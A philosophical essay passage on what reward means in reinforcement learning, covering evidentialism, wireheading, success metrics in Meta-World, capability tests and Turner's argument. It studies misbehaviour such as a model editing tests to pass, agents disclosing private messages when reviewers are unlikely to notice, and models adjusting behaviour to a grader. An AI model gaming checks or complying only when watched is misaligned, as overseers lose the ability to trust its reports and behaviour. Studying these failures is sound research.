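*Reward Function Design*, an online essay from December 2025, contains a case that is difficult for this view. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce reward, but their learned value function counts against taking it, and they act on that. Some people with an addiction take disulfiram or naltrexone, which the essay describes as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their values. They appear to be knowingly acting against reward.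 Sripada could answer that a person loses more reward through addiction in the long run than the drug provides, so an accurate value function would favour refusing it. That answer works for real drugs, but it would not explain why someone might turn down a drug that was harmless and never wore off.

In the corridor's switch test, only the switch gives a signal. If that signal counts as the agent's reward, Sripada's argument implies that a competent agent that knows about the switch would walk to it, as the signal policy does. An agent with the coin policy goes to the coin, even though its beliefs about the switch are true. Sripada could say that the agent's value function is out of date, but a frozen policy need not contain a value function or anything else that predicts reward. The argument applies directly to agents that choose by predicted reward, as R-Max does. Applying it to another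 trained agent requires showing that the agent chooses that way.

### Inborn signals and acquired goals

De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two common answers to what reward corresponds to in people. Nativists identify it with inborn signals, which primary reinforcers such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger without learning. On their view, everything else gets its value by predicting those signals, so a $20 note is valuable in the way the sound is valuable to the mouse. Much of neuroscience assumes this view, and it suits temporal-difference learning, which needs fixed kinds of stimuli to produce a stable number.

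One objection is that nativism makes science and love mere means to stimulating the primary reinforcers. Philosophers have long objected in similar terms to psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. Another objection is that if reward is the signal itself, the best possible life consists of wireheading, which means stimulating that signal directly, as by pressing a button. But people see the nearest everyday equivalents, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and they can resist them on reflection.

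A nativist can reply that inborn rewards include more than food and sex. *Reward Function Design* also includes social drives, which a thought alone can trigger. Someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment. The essay also imagines an offer of a bubble tea for one's spouse in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect us. Its author would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant. This makes nativism a more believable account of where concern for others comes from. It doesn't answer the wireheading objection, because if the unpleasant signal were all that mattered, forgetting about the aliens would be as good as sparing them.

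On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a mathematical conjecture or seeing their children flourish. This fits how people ordinarily explain actions, by beliefs and desires. De Font-Reaulx objects that it doesn't explain where the goals come from. People presumably acquire new goals by learning, and learning needs a target, but on this view the goals were supposed to be the target. The view also puts proving a conjecture and tasting sugar in the same category, although they play very different roles in the mind.

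Sripada's account of "reward attachment" combines parts of both views and may stop the regress. A child might enjoy watching athletic feats and spending time with their father and friends, which Sripada treats as innately rewarding. Through these experiences, the child becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team's fortunes then produce reward signals too. The child acquires this attachment with the guidance of an inborn basis. When Sripada calls the reward function fixed, the fixed part here is that basis, while the objects of attachment depend on where the child grows up.

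If the signal is the reward, as nativists hold for people, then walking to the switch in the corridor is a success for any agent, including one that has only ever gone after coins. On the goal-based view, it is a success only for an agent that has acquired the signal as a goal. An agent that has acquired the coin as its goal succeeds by reaching the coin. Neither agent can have acquired the wrong goal by its own standard, because its only standard is the goals it has acquired.

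### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution, evidentialism, separates what updates the learner from what the learner is trying to get. Reward signals update the learner, but it is trying to get a hidden quantity called "basic value", and the signals are evidence about how much of it a situation contains. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the object is. Similarly, a pleasant taste produces a reward signal, which raises the estimated value of the food. In both cases, the signal is evidence for the estimate but isn't what the estimate is about.

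The formal version changes one part of the Markov decision process. In the standard process, the agent learns from the reward r and also tries to maximise it. In the new one, each step has a basic value that depends on a hidden parameter θ (theta). If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the basic value of that step is u(s, a, s′; θ). The agent never sees the parameter's true value, θ\*, but after each step it receives an observation, o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. It tries to maximise long-run basic value given θ\*.

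An ideal agent would consider many hypotheses about θ and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after every observation. It would value a state by averaging the state's value under each hypothesis, weighted by probability. If the true hypothesis is among those considered and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the agent's estimates approach the correct values.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning can get there too, without any hypotheses. The learner simply uses o where the rule above has r. De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this to work, which is that the signal be right on average for each kind of step:

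E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′; θ\*).

Here E stands for the average over many occasions. The convergence result also assumes that the learner keeps a separate entry for every state, as R-Max does, rather than approximating them all with a neural network.

Suppose eating an apple has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The signal is wrong every time, but the errors cancel out, and the estimate settles at 1 as long as the corrections get smaller over time. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, basic value for the agent is healthy eating, but the signal tracks sugar. If a sweet has a basic value of −1 but its sugar always produces a signal of 2, the estimate settles at 2. The agent will prefer sweets to apples, and eating more sweets will not correct the mistake.

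An agent that eats sweets because they produce reward does well if it is trying to get reward, but has been misled if it is trying to eat healthily. The program could be the same in both cases, because the update rule differs only in the letter used for the reward signal. Evidentialism therefore needs some fact about the agent, beyond its learning rule, that makes basic value its target.

### Why faking the signal gains nothing

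Such a fact could show up in how an agent handles a signal it knows is unreliable. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay that also treats reward as evidence, gives the example of trying escamoles, which are ant larvae. Someone who enjoys them concludes that escamoles are good. Lorell discusses the opposite case, where someone gets a low reward but knows that humans have a hardwired aversion to ants in the mouth. The aversion partly explains the low reward, so the reward is weaker evidence that the person doesn't value escamoles, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain if you know the sprinklers were on.

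De Font-Reaulx applies this reasoning to wireheading, arguing that a manufactured reward signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. An agent that knows where the signal came from can disregard it. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't deliberately produce such a signal, because it would only be misinforming itself about what it wants.

The corridor can show how this works, if we let the agent go on learning. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent sure that coins have basic value and 10 per cent sure that switches do. It expects a signal at the switch with probability 0.9 if switches have value, and 0.1 if they don't. It steps on the switch and the signal arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that switches have value becomes

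(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

A second signal raises it to 0.9, and the agent has been fooled. Now suppose the agent knows that someone wired the switch to send a signal regardless of what has value. The signal is then certain under both hypotheses, and the calculation becomes

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

The probability does not change, however many times the agent steps on the switch. An informed agent would therefore walk to the coin, even though the coin no longer gives a signal.

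A plain temporal-difference learner has no such protection, because it doesn't represent where a signal came from. It would learn to value the switch at 1, whatever we take its rewards to be evidence of. Resistance to faking comes from the agent's ability to reason about the source of its signals, so designers who wanted to rely on it would have to build or train that ability. They would also need the agent to find out about the wiring before it came to believe the false signals.

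The signal policy is still possible under evidentialism. If an agent's target is the signal itself, every signal is perfect evidence that it has hit the target, so stepping on the switch is a success. De Font-Reaulx treats standard reinforcement learning as this special case. The argument about faking shows what a rational agent with a separate target would do, but not whether training produces such agents.

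### What the hidden quantity could be

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates how strongly an agent is motivated, and denies that this implies objective values that exist whatever anyone wants. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt optimises for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing in the world is holy.

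Kurt's case makes the theory easier to accept as psychology but harder to use as a standard of success. If nothing is holy, none of Kurt's estimates is closer to the truth than any other, and no signal can mislead him about the real amount. The convergence result assumes a true θ\*, and something has to determine what it is. *The Pursuit of Value*, De Font-Reaulx's doctoral dissertation, offers a partial answer for living things. It compares value to weight, which a rational agent estimates but doesn't determine. It also suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret reward-like signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us.

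A designer, rather than evolution, could give an artificial agent a target that differs from its reward signal. De Font-Reaulx cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016 in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing exactly what it is. The hidden parameter is what the person wants, so the designer has built in the agent's standard of success. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a model in which the agent never perceives reward directly but can estimate it through an experiment that may be costly. The paper gives a bound on regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy. These models show that engineers can specify an agent whose target differs from its signal, but not that ordinary training produces one.

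Evidentialism is also compatible with much of Sripada's argument. According to de Font-Reaulx, basic value never changes, and only the agent's estimates of it do. An agent with a bad θ\* would pursue bad things more effectively if it came to know its target perfectly. The two philosophers agree that learning needs a fixed target, and evidentialism adds that an agent can be wrong about that target. An agent in the corridor could therefore collect every available reward and still fail by its own standard.

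### A standard for the agent or a slot in the code

*Two notions of a goal*, also by de Font-Reaulx, applies a similar separation to learning and acting. An agent learns by improving its estimates of how much different states will contribute to its success metric, and it acts by pursuing the target states it has learned. A frozen policy only acts, whereas animals learn and act throughout their lives. On this account, terminal and instrumental goals are both target states. For example, a mathematician may plan to read up on a field in order to prove a conjecture. In that plan, the proof is the terminal goal and the reading is instrumental, wherever the wish to prove the conjecture came from.

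The essay uses this distinction to qualify Turner's view that reward only reinforces the computations behind an action. De Font-Reaulx agrees that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward itself, but argues that reward is still a success metric, partly because of exploration. An agent that keeps learning must sometimes give up a known reward to look for a better one, and it needs a common measure to weigh the two. This is a good argument about agents that do weigh them, but many programs explore more crudely. DQN, for example, made a random move some of the time. A frozen policy doesn't learn from exploring, so the argument gives no reason to think that reward is still its metric.

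In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, de Font-Reaulx, writing as paul dfr, described two interpretations of the reward signal. On the constitutive interpretation, which de Font-Reaulx takes to be the textbook one, the signal is what the agent is optimising for. On the evidential interpretation, the signal is evidence of what the agent is optimising for. De Font-Reaulx suggests that the difference matters in practice, because an agent that is unsure whether its signal is accurate may later discover that it was wrong about what has value, and so has a reason to avoid irreversible actions.

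Another participant rejected both views and replied that a reward function is "whatever function occupies this particular slot" in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Running the algorithm gradually builds a trained agent, and how that agent relates to the reward function is a question for computer science. Most algorithms would produce a reward maximiser if they had unlimited time in a finite environment and explored all of it. Under other conditions, the agent might not care about the reward function or even be aware of it.

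The participant and De Font-Reaulx disagreed partly about whose success they were discussing. The participant used "success" for an AI that is trying to do what its programmer wanted, and asked who was supposed to be interpreting the reward function. De Font-Reaulx answered that "success metric" meant success from the agent's own perspective. When the participant asked for examples of algorithms of each type, De Font-Reaulx named temporal-difference learning as constitutive. De Font-Reaulx didn't know of a well-known evidential algorithm, but described one that could be built, in which the signal equals the hidden value plus random noise.

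The request for examples was fair, because if two interpretations fit the same code equally well, choosing between them doesn't help an engineer predict what the agent will do. The distinction matters when the program itself represents the hidden quantity, for example through a set of hypotheses about θ. Temporal-difference learning has no such representation. Its update rule converges under either interpretation, which helps de Font-Reaulx show that evidentialism is compatible with standard algorithms, but also means that the success of those algorithms is not evidence for evidentialism.

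The slot view does not determine whether an agent with the signal policy succeeds at the switch. The designers can say whether they wanted the agent to go there, and studying the agent might reveal why it went. The contents of the slot do not answer either question. Training has also stopped in the switch test, so no learning algorithm is using the signal.

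## When a trained agent can be said to succeed, fail, try or comply

Engineers can avoid part of this dispute by measuring success separately from the reward. Meta-World does this in its widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, which include opening a door, pressing a button and moving an object to a target.

### A flag, a score and an aim

In *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm receives a reward from 0 to 10 at each step. It gets partial credit for reaching towards an object, grasping it and carrying it towards the target, so that existing algorithms can learn the task at all. Because the amount of reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is, *Meta-World* gives each task its own test of success, typically whether the object is within a small distance of the target, such as 5 cm.

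The Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, tells researchers to judge agents by a success flag and not by the reward they collect in training. According to its *Evaluation*, the flag changes from 0 to 1 when the arm accomplishes the task, and an episode counts as a success if the flag is 1 at any step. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) is stricter and counts an episode as a success only if the arm meets the condition at the last step, which is closer to what people would want from a real robot.

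Suppose the task is to move a puck to a target, and an episode lasts 500 steps. One arm holds the puck 6 cm from the target and averages 7 points a step. A second arm fumbles for 449 steps at 1 point each, then puts the puck on the target and leaves it there, earning 10 points a step. A third knocks the puck across the target and off the table. The arm earns 10 points for the one step when the puck is on the target and 1 point for every other step. The figures are illustrative, and the returns are undiscounted.

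| What the arm does | Return | Flag is 1 at some step | Flag is 1 at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the puck 6 cm away | 3,500 | No | No |
| Fumbles, then places the puck | 959 | Yes | Yes |
| Swats the puck across the target | 509 | Yes | No |

The arm with the highest return is the only one that fails by the official rule. Whether it also fails by its policy's own goal depends on what that goal is. The episode is a complete success if training has produced a policy that aims to hold the puck near the target, but a failure if the policy aims at the target and misjudges distances. The arm could move the same way in both cases.

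The third arm shows that the flag is also only a proxy for what the designers want. They presumably want the puck to stay on the target, which the official rule doesn't require.

Researchers can make the score match the flag more closely by using the flag as the reward. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this, with a reward of 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off. The two can still differ if the episode continues after the first success. An arm that keeps the puck on the target receives 1 at every step, while an arm that loses it after one step receives 1 in total, and the evaluation counts both as successes.

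A separate success flag also lets researchers compare reward functions. Meta-World's developers replaced the original reward functions with new ones, and researchers went on comparing results from the two versions as if they were the same. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same methods trained on both. On a set of ten tasks, the success rate rose from 26.2% with the old rewards to 73.6% with the new ones for a method called PaCo, and from 71.4% to 84.9% for another called Soft Modularization. McLean and colleagues think the new rewards work better because they have a similar scale across tasks, which makes values easier to learn.

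Comparing returns could not have shown this improvement, because the old and new rewards were on different scales. For one task, the old reward reached about 1,200 a step on success, compared with 10 for the new one. These researchers treat reward as a means of training the arm, and judge it by how often the arm completes the task.

### What it takes to try

A success rate measures how often an agent succeeded under certain conditions. It doesn't by itself show what the agent *can* do, because the agent might have succeeded by coincidence or failed because it was doing something else. Harding and Sharadin (2024) analyse claims about what models can do, mainly for language models, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin is sorting the vases by their condition, and the forgeries happen to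 be the worn ones, his perfect record doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

On this account, a model can do X if trying to do X would reliably succeed under some conditions, such as with a suitable prompt. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at X. Trying in this sense doesn't imply that the model has a will or feels effort.

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test for whether a model is trying to do X. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question, it still gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to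 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add.

A wrong answer counts against a model's ability only if the model was trying. To evaluate the ability, a researcher therefore collects many outputs under several sets of conditions, discards those that fail the test for trying, and checks how often the rest are correct. The result is less reliable if the researcher has to discard most of the outputs.

Fine-tuning on human preferences can change a model's behaviour a lot without changing its abilities. A model that refuses to write hate speech can usually still write it, and people find prompts that get around the refusal. According to Harding and Sharadin, the fine-tuning mostly changes what the model tries to do.

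A harder case is a model that would never try to do X, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but we would probably still say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin can account for this by requiring that the model has a practically available action, meaning one it is reasonably likely to take, and that trying to take that action would result in its doing X.

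### When the aim is the score

Harding and Sharadin leave open how best to test for trying in agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, but their test gives sensible results in the corridor. Moving the coin changes what an agent must do to reach it. An agent with the rightward policy ignores the change, so it wasn't trying to reach the coin, and its success in the original corridor was a coincidence. An agent with the signal policy passes this part of the test and fails only in the switch test, where moving the reward affects what it does. An agent trying to reach the coin shouldn't be affected by that move.

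When a model is meant for a particular use, Harding and Sharadin consider only changes it could encounter there. An agent that pursues the signal therefore counts as trying to reach coins if there are no switches where it will work. This is reasonable if the question is about ability, because a taxi driver who works only for the fare still tries to reach the airport, and a model that does sums only to get a high score still does sums.

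The answer is different when the model can get the score without doing X. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it edits the tests. It wasn't trying to write a working program, so the evaluator learns nothing from the output about whether it could have written one. The evaluator can find out by locking the tests, so that a working program is the only way to score. If the model now writes one, it has the ability, but we still don't know what it will do when the tests are unlocked.

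Designers can test whether a robot arm lacks ability or has a different aim by changing where the puck and target start. If an arm follows the puck and the target wherever they are placed but always drops the puck on the way, it is trying and failing, so it lacks the ability under those conditions. The arm that holds the puck 6 cm from the target also follows the target, so moving the target doesn't reveal whether it has a different aim. The designers could instead start an episode with the puck already on the target. An arm that aims to get the puck there will leave it alone, while one that aims to hold the puck nearby will pick it up.

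The arm that swats the puck succeeds in a way its designers didn't intend. It can bring the puck within 5 cm of the target, which is all the official rule requires, but it may be unable to put the puck down there, so its designers need a better test of success. More practice might help the arm that drops the puck. The arm with a different aim might only get better at holding the puck in the wrong place if it practises under the same rewards.

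### Norms as prices

An agent that complies with a rule while someone is watching may still not treat the rule as binding. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training by reward teaches an agent to treat a norm only as a penalty to weigh against gains. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) set out the argument premise by premise in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*.

Their example is an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must not reveal the private messages it handles. If the agent treats this norm as a constraint, closing the deal gives it no reason to reveal a message. Another norm may still override the constraint, for example if a message contains a threat to someone's safety. If the agent treats the norm as a penalty, it weighs the penalty for revealing a message against the value of the deal.

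Suppose the deal is worth 10, and training penalises any disclosure that reviewers notice by 30. If they notice with probability p, the expected gain from disclosing is 10 − 30p, which is positive when p is below one third. If the deal is worth 50, the gain is positive even when the agent is certain to be caught. A penalty can therefore fail to deter disclosure because reviewers are too unlikely to notice it or because the deal is worth too much.

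The later paper has seven premises, which are roughly these:

1. Reward-based training shapes a policy only through the rewards it gives to behaviour that it scores.
2. A reward can teach a norm only as a cost of breaking it, and cannot remove an action from the options the policy weighs.
3. Training charges that cost only when the scoring process notices a violation.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and in some scored episodes only an unnoticed violation will finish it.
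5. Agents in use mostly act where nobody scores them, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and meet gains larger than the price they learned.
6. Some norms should hold however much the agent's task would gain from a violation.
7. Relying on an agent to keep those norms requires evidence of what it does unnoticed, and nothing currently provides it.

Baum and colleagues infer from the first two premises that training instils norms only as penalties that enough reward can outweigh. They infer from the first and third that training penalises neither a policy that always complies nor one that complies only where someone would notice a violation. Given the fourth premise, training favours the second policy. They conclude that designers should make violations of the most important norms impossible, for example by denying an agent access to a file.

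The fourth premise requires the policy to distinguish disclosures that reviewers would catch from those they would miss. Suppose that in 100 stalled negotiations only a disclosure would close the deal, and that reviewers would catch it in 90 of them. A policy that never discloses earns nothing. A policy that discloses only in the other 10 earns 100 without any penalty, so training favours it. If the policy can't distinguish those 10 from the rest, each disclosure has an expected value of 10 − 30 × 0.9 = −17, and never disclosing is better.

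Without the second premise, the arguments about unnoticed violations would still hold, but there would be no reason to think that a trained agent must break a norm whenever the gain is large enough.

This premise is open to doubt because it infers what the policy is like from the reward, and the policy need not contain any number that represents the penalty. Training might produce an agent that weighs the benefit of each disclosure against the penalty, or one that never considers disclosure at all, and both would avoid the penalty. People also learn some norms partly through praise and punishment, and afterwards they don't always weigh the punishment against the benefit of breaking the norm.

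Baum and colleagues concede much of this. They say their claim is about what the training objective encodes and selects for, and that something like a constraint might emerge inside the network. They also accept that the second premise doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, because imitation doesn't penalise violations. Developers often use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model.

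Another objection is that developers now give models written rules, which the models consult as they work. Baum and colleagues reply that training by reward also shapes how a model responds to those rules, so a model might follow them only where doing so is rewarded. This is a fair warning, but a language model has already learned a good deal about rules and promises from human text before training by reward begins.

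Their main defence is that nothing in the objective selects for a constraint, and that behaviour can't show whether one has emerged. How strongly training works against a constraint depends on how often it includes tasks that the agent can finish only through a hidden violation. If such tasks are rare, the two policies earn almost the same reward, and other influences, such as a tendency to learn simpler policies, may determine which one the agent learns. *Norms at a Price* doesn't say which policy those influences favour.

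The point about evidence is stronger. An experimenter could vary the value of the deal to see whether the agent discloses at any of the values tried. Testing what the agent does unnoticed is harder, because the experimenter has to notice a violation to record it, and so can only make the agent believe that nobody is watching. Disclosure would then show that the agent's compliance was conditional, but an agent that stays silent may have recognised the test, and some models do adjust their behaviour to suit a grader. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of a constraint, but this doesn't prove that training by reward cannot produce one.

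### Right and wrong

Some researchers try to put morality into the reward itself. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that applying words such as "right" and "good" to the resulting agents requires a standard, which a reward function can supply. If the function represents the agent's self-interest, an action is good for the agent when its reward is positive, and right when it belongs to the optimal policy. In the stepping-stone example of Marklund and colleagues, stepping on the stone is bad in itself but right as part of the best cycle. On Knoks and Slavkovik's account, an action can be *morally* right only if there is a separate reward function for morality.

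Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to an example called Cake or Death, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. In one state baking earns a reward of 1, and in the other killing earns 3. The agent can also ask which is ethical before it acts. If the two states are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking has no penalty, then asking first has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for killing immediately and 0.5 for baking immediately. Although asking sounds sensible, the example implies that killing three people is morally right in the second state. "Right" here means only "optimal according to this reward function", and a reward function can be morally terrible.

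In another example, a program learns to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It combines a policy that maximises points with one learned from demonstrations of ghost-free play. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards inferred from the demonstrations mix the aims of the game with the intended ban on eating ghosts. Without a separate moral reward function, they see no basis for calling any of the behaviour moral. This seems too strict, because the designers could judge Pac-Man by whether it eats ghosts, just as Meta-World's flag is a standard of success whether or not anyone uses it as a reward.

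A third approach ranks several values, each with its own reward function. The agent maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value first and uses the next only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking would stop a large gain from outweighing a norm, though practical methods only approximate such a ranking, and it still covers only violations that someone notices. Like Knoks and Slavkovik, they also point out that a ranking puts the values in the same order in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but keeping a promise may sometimes matter more than someone's welfare.

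Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish a right action from a fitting response, which depends on the agent's reasons. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same amount to look good does not. In reinforcement learning, however, they call a choice fitting if it is part of the optimal policy, so both donations could be fitting. The email agent's silence would likewise be equally fitting whether the agent kept quiet because the message was private or because a reviewer was watching.

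## What learning algorithms do with the reward signal

The effect of rewarding the email agent depends on the learning algorithm, whatever the agent's reasons for keeping quiet. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers policy-gradient, value-based and model-based methods, each of which uses reward at a different point.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and τ for a whole episode. The designers want a high average return,

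J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ),

where P(τ; θ) is the probability of the episode under the policy, R(τ) is its return, and the sum runs over all possible episodes. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, works out which change in θ would raise J fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇J. Changing θ changes how likely an episode is but not the return it earns, so

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ; θ) ∇log P(τ; θ) R(τ).

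The second step uses a rule from calculus, that the slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. Now, the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. What remains is an average over episodes:

∇J = average of [R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a | s)].

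Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. A program can estimate this average by running the policy and recording the states, actions and rewards. The estimate doesn't require a model of the environment or an explanation of why an episode earned its return.

The corridor with the coin shows the size of one update. Suppose the policy keeps a score for each action in cell 3, and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. Both scores start at 0, so left and right each have a probability of 0.5. The agent goes right and fetches the coin, for a return of 0.9. For a softmax policy, the slope of log π(right) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to the score for right, and −0.5 with respect to the score for left. With a learning rate of 0.1,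 the score for right rises by

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045,

and the score for left falls by the same amount. The probability of going right becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.09), or about 0.52.

A return of 1.8 would have changed the scores twice as much, and a return of 0 would have left them unchanged. Reward scales the update but is not an input to the policy. In OpenAI's sample code, the function that picks an action receives only an observation. The program stores the rewards in a separate list and later uses their sum to weight the actions the agent took. The agent can see its reward only if the designers put it in the observation, for example by leaving the score visible on a game screen.

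Most implementations also subtract a baseline, such as the return the agent usually gets from that state. If the baseline is 0.4, fetching the coin has a weight of 0.5, while walking to the empty end has a weight of −0.4 and makes going left less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because it shifts the score for right one way when the agent goes right and the other way when it goes left, and these shifts cancel on average. For the same reason, designers could add 100 to the return of every episode without changing what the agent learns on average. The update depends on how an outcome compares with the others the agent has tried, so a reward of 1 doesn't necessarily make an action more likely.

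### Q-learning

Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, learns a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the algorithm applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the temporal-difference error δ again, now with discounting and a choice of actions.

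Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent happens to walk straight to the coin in four episodes.

| Episodes completed | Estimate for right in cell 4 | Estimate for right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 |

The first episode doesn't change the estimate for cell 3, because the estimate for cell 4 was still 0 when the agent passed through. In the second episode, the reward also affects cell 3, raising its estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With more episodes, the estimates for cells 4 and 3 approach their true returns of 1 and 0.9.

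These numbers are predictions of reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest one, so reward enters the decision more directly than it does with a policy gradient. But the prediction is stored under "right in cell 3", and the table doesn't record whether the coin or the signal made going right worthwhile. If the designers freeze the table before running the switch test, the agent still walks right, like the rightward policy. If they let it keep learning and it sometimes tries going left, it comes to prefer the switch, as any plain temporal-difference learner would, and then behaves like the signal policy.

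The agent also acts on mistakes in its estimates. If a state has ten actions, each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates of them are off by random amounts, the largest estimate will almost certainly be above 0. Q-learning uses that estimate as the value of the state, so the agent may favour the state over a better one.

### Planning with a model

A model-based agent such as R-Max uses its model of the environment to compare plans by predicted reward before it moves. In cell 3, it calculates 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for walking right to the coin and 0 for walking left.

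A model-based agent can respond to changed rewards before it receives them. If someone edits its model to predict a reward of 1 for arriving at cell 1 and 0 for the coin, its next calculation favours left, even if it has never been to cell 1. A Q-learning agent would have to go there several times before its table changed enough. An agent trained by policy gradient would have to reach cell 1 by chance, and the algorithm would then have to make the steps that led there more likely.

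### Turner's argument

Engineers often describe all these agents as pursuing reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, discusses a model that is rewarded partly for a correct answer and partly for putting its answer in a box. When the problems are too hard, the format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The book calls the format reward the one "the model will chase".

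The policy gradient explains the same result without assuming that the model was pursuing reward. Some of the model's early attempts had boxes, and those attempts earned more reward, so the updates made boxes more likely. The updates couldn't strengthen correct answers because the model hardly ever produced one. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* uses explanations of this kind to make a general argument. Its main claim is that it is not true by definition that a trained agent optimises reward.

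Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't sound like something an agent must want. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself, when no past update has strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. If the robot cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to put away less rubbish in future.

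Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects agents with high reward, it must produce agents that optimise reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it, and adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training, as the coin does in the corridor.

Another argument relies on theorems that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that these theorems assume the learner explores everything. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually learn to travel across the world to take cocaine, because the drug is so rewarding.

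Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but acknowledged in a November 2022 correction that this isn't true in general. For example, a positive reward below the baseline makes the rewarded action less likely. In a September 2023 note, Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE, the basic method derived above, and PPO, a later variant often used to train language models. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, maximises reward by construction, and expects intelligent trained agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

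The derivation fully supports the point about definitions, since reward multiplies an update and the mathematics doesn't specify what the resulting policy represents or pursues. The essay also predicts that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward. The derivation alone doesn't establish this, because whether they do also depends on which behaviours occur during training and how well each scores.

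### Agents that choose by predicted reward

Planning agents are the obvious counterexample, and people have argued about AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a search through possible moves with a neural network that estimates who will win from each position. Some argue that it plainly optimises reward, because its estimates get closer to the true results the more it searches. Go programs that search this way will give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, since they are rewarded for winning by any margin. Turner answers that the network learned its judgments from past rewards, and that the whole system may be optimising something that coincided with reward, such as winning.

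These programs sacrifice territory, so they aren't pursuing it. The sacrifices can't show whether the programs are pursuing victory or the signal for victory, because the two occur together in every game of Go, as the coin and the signal do in the original corridor.

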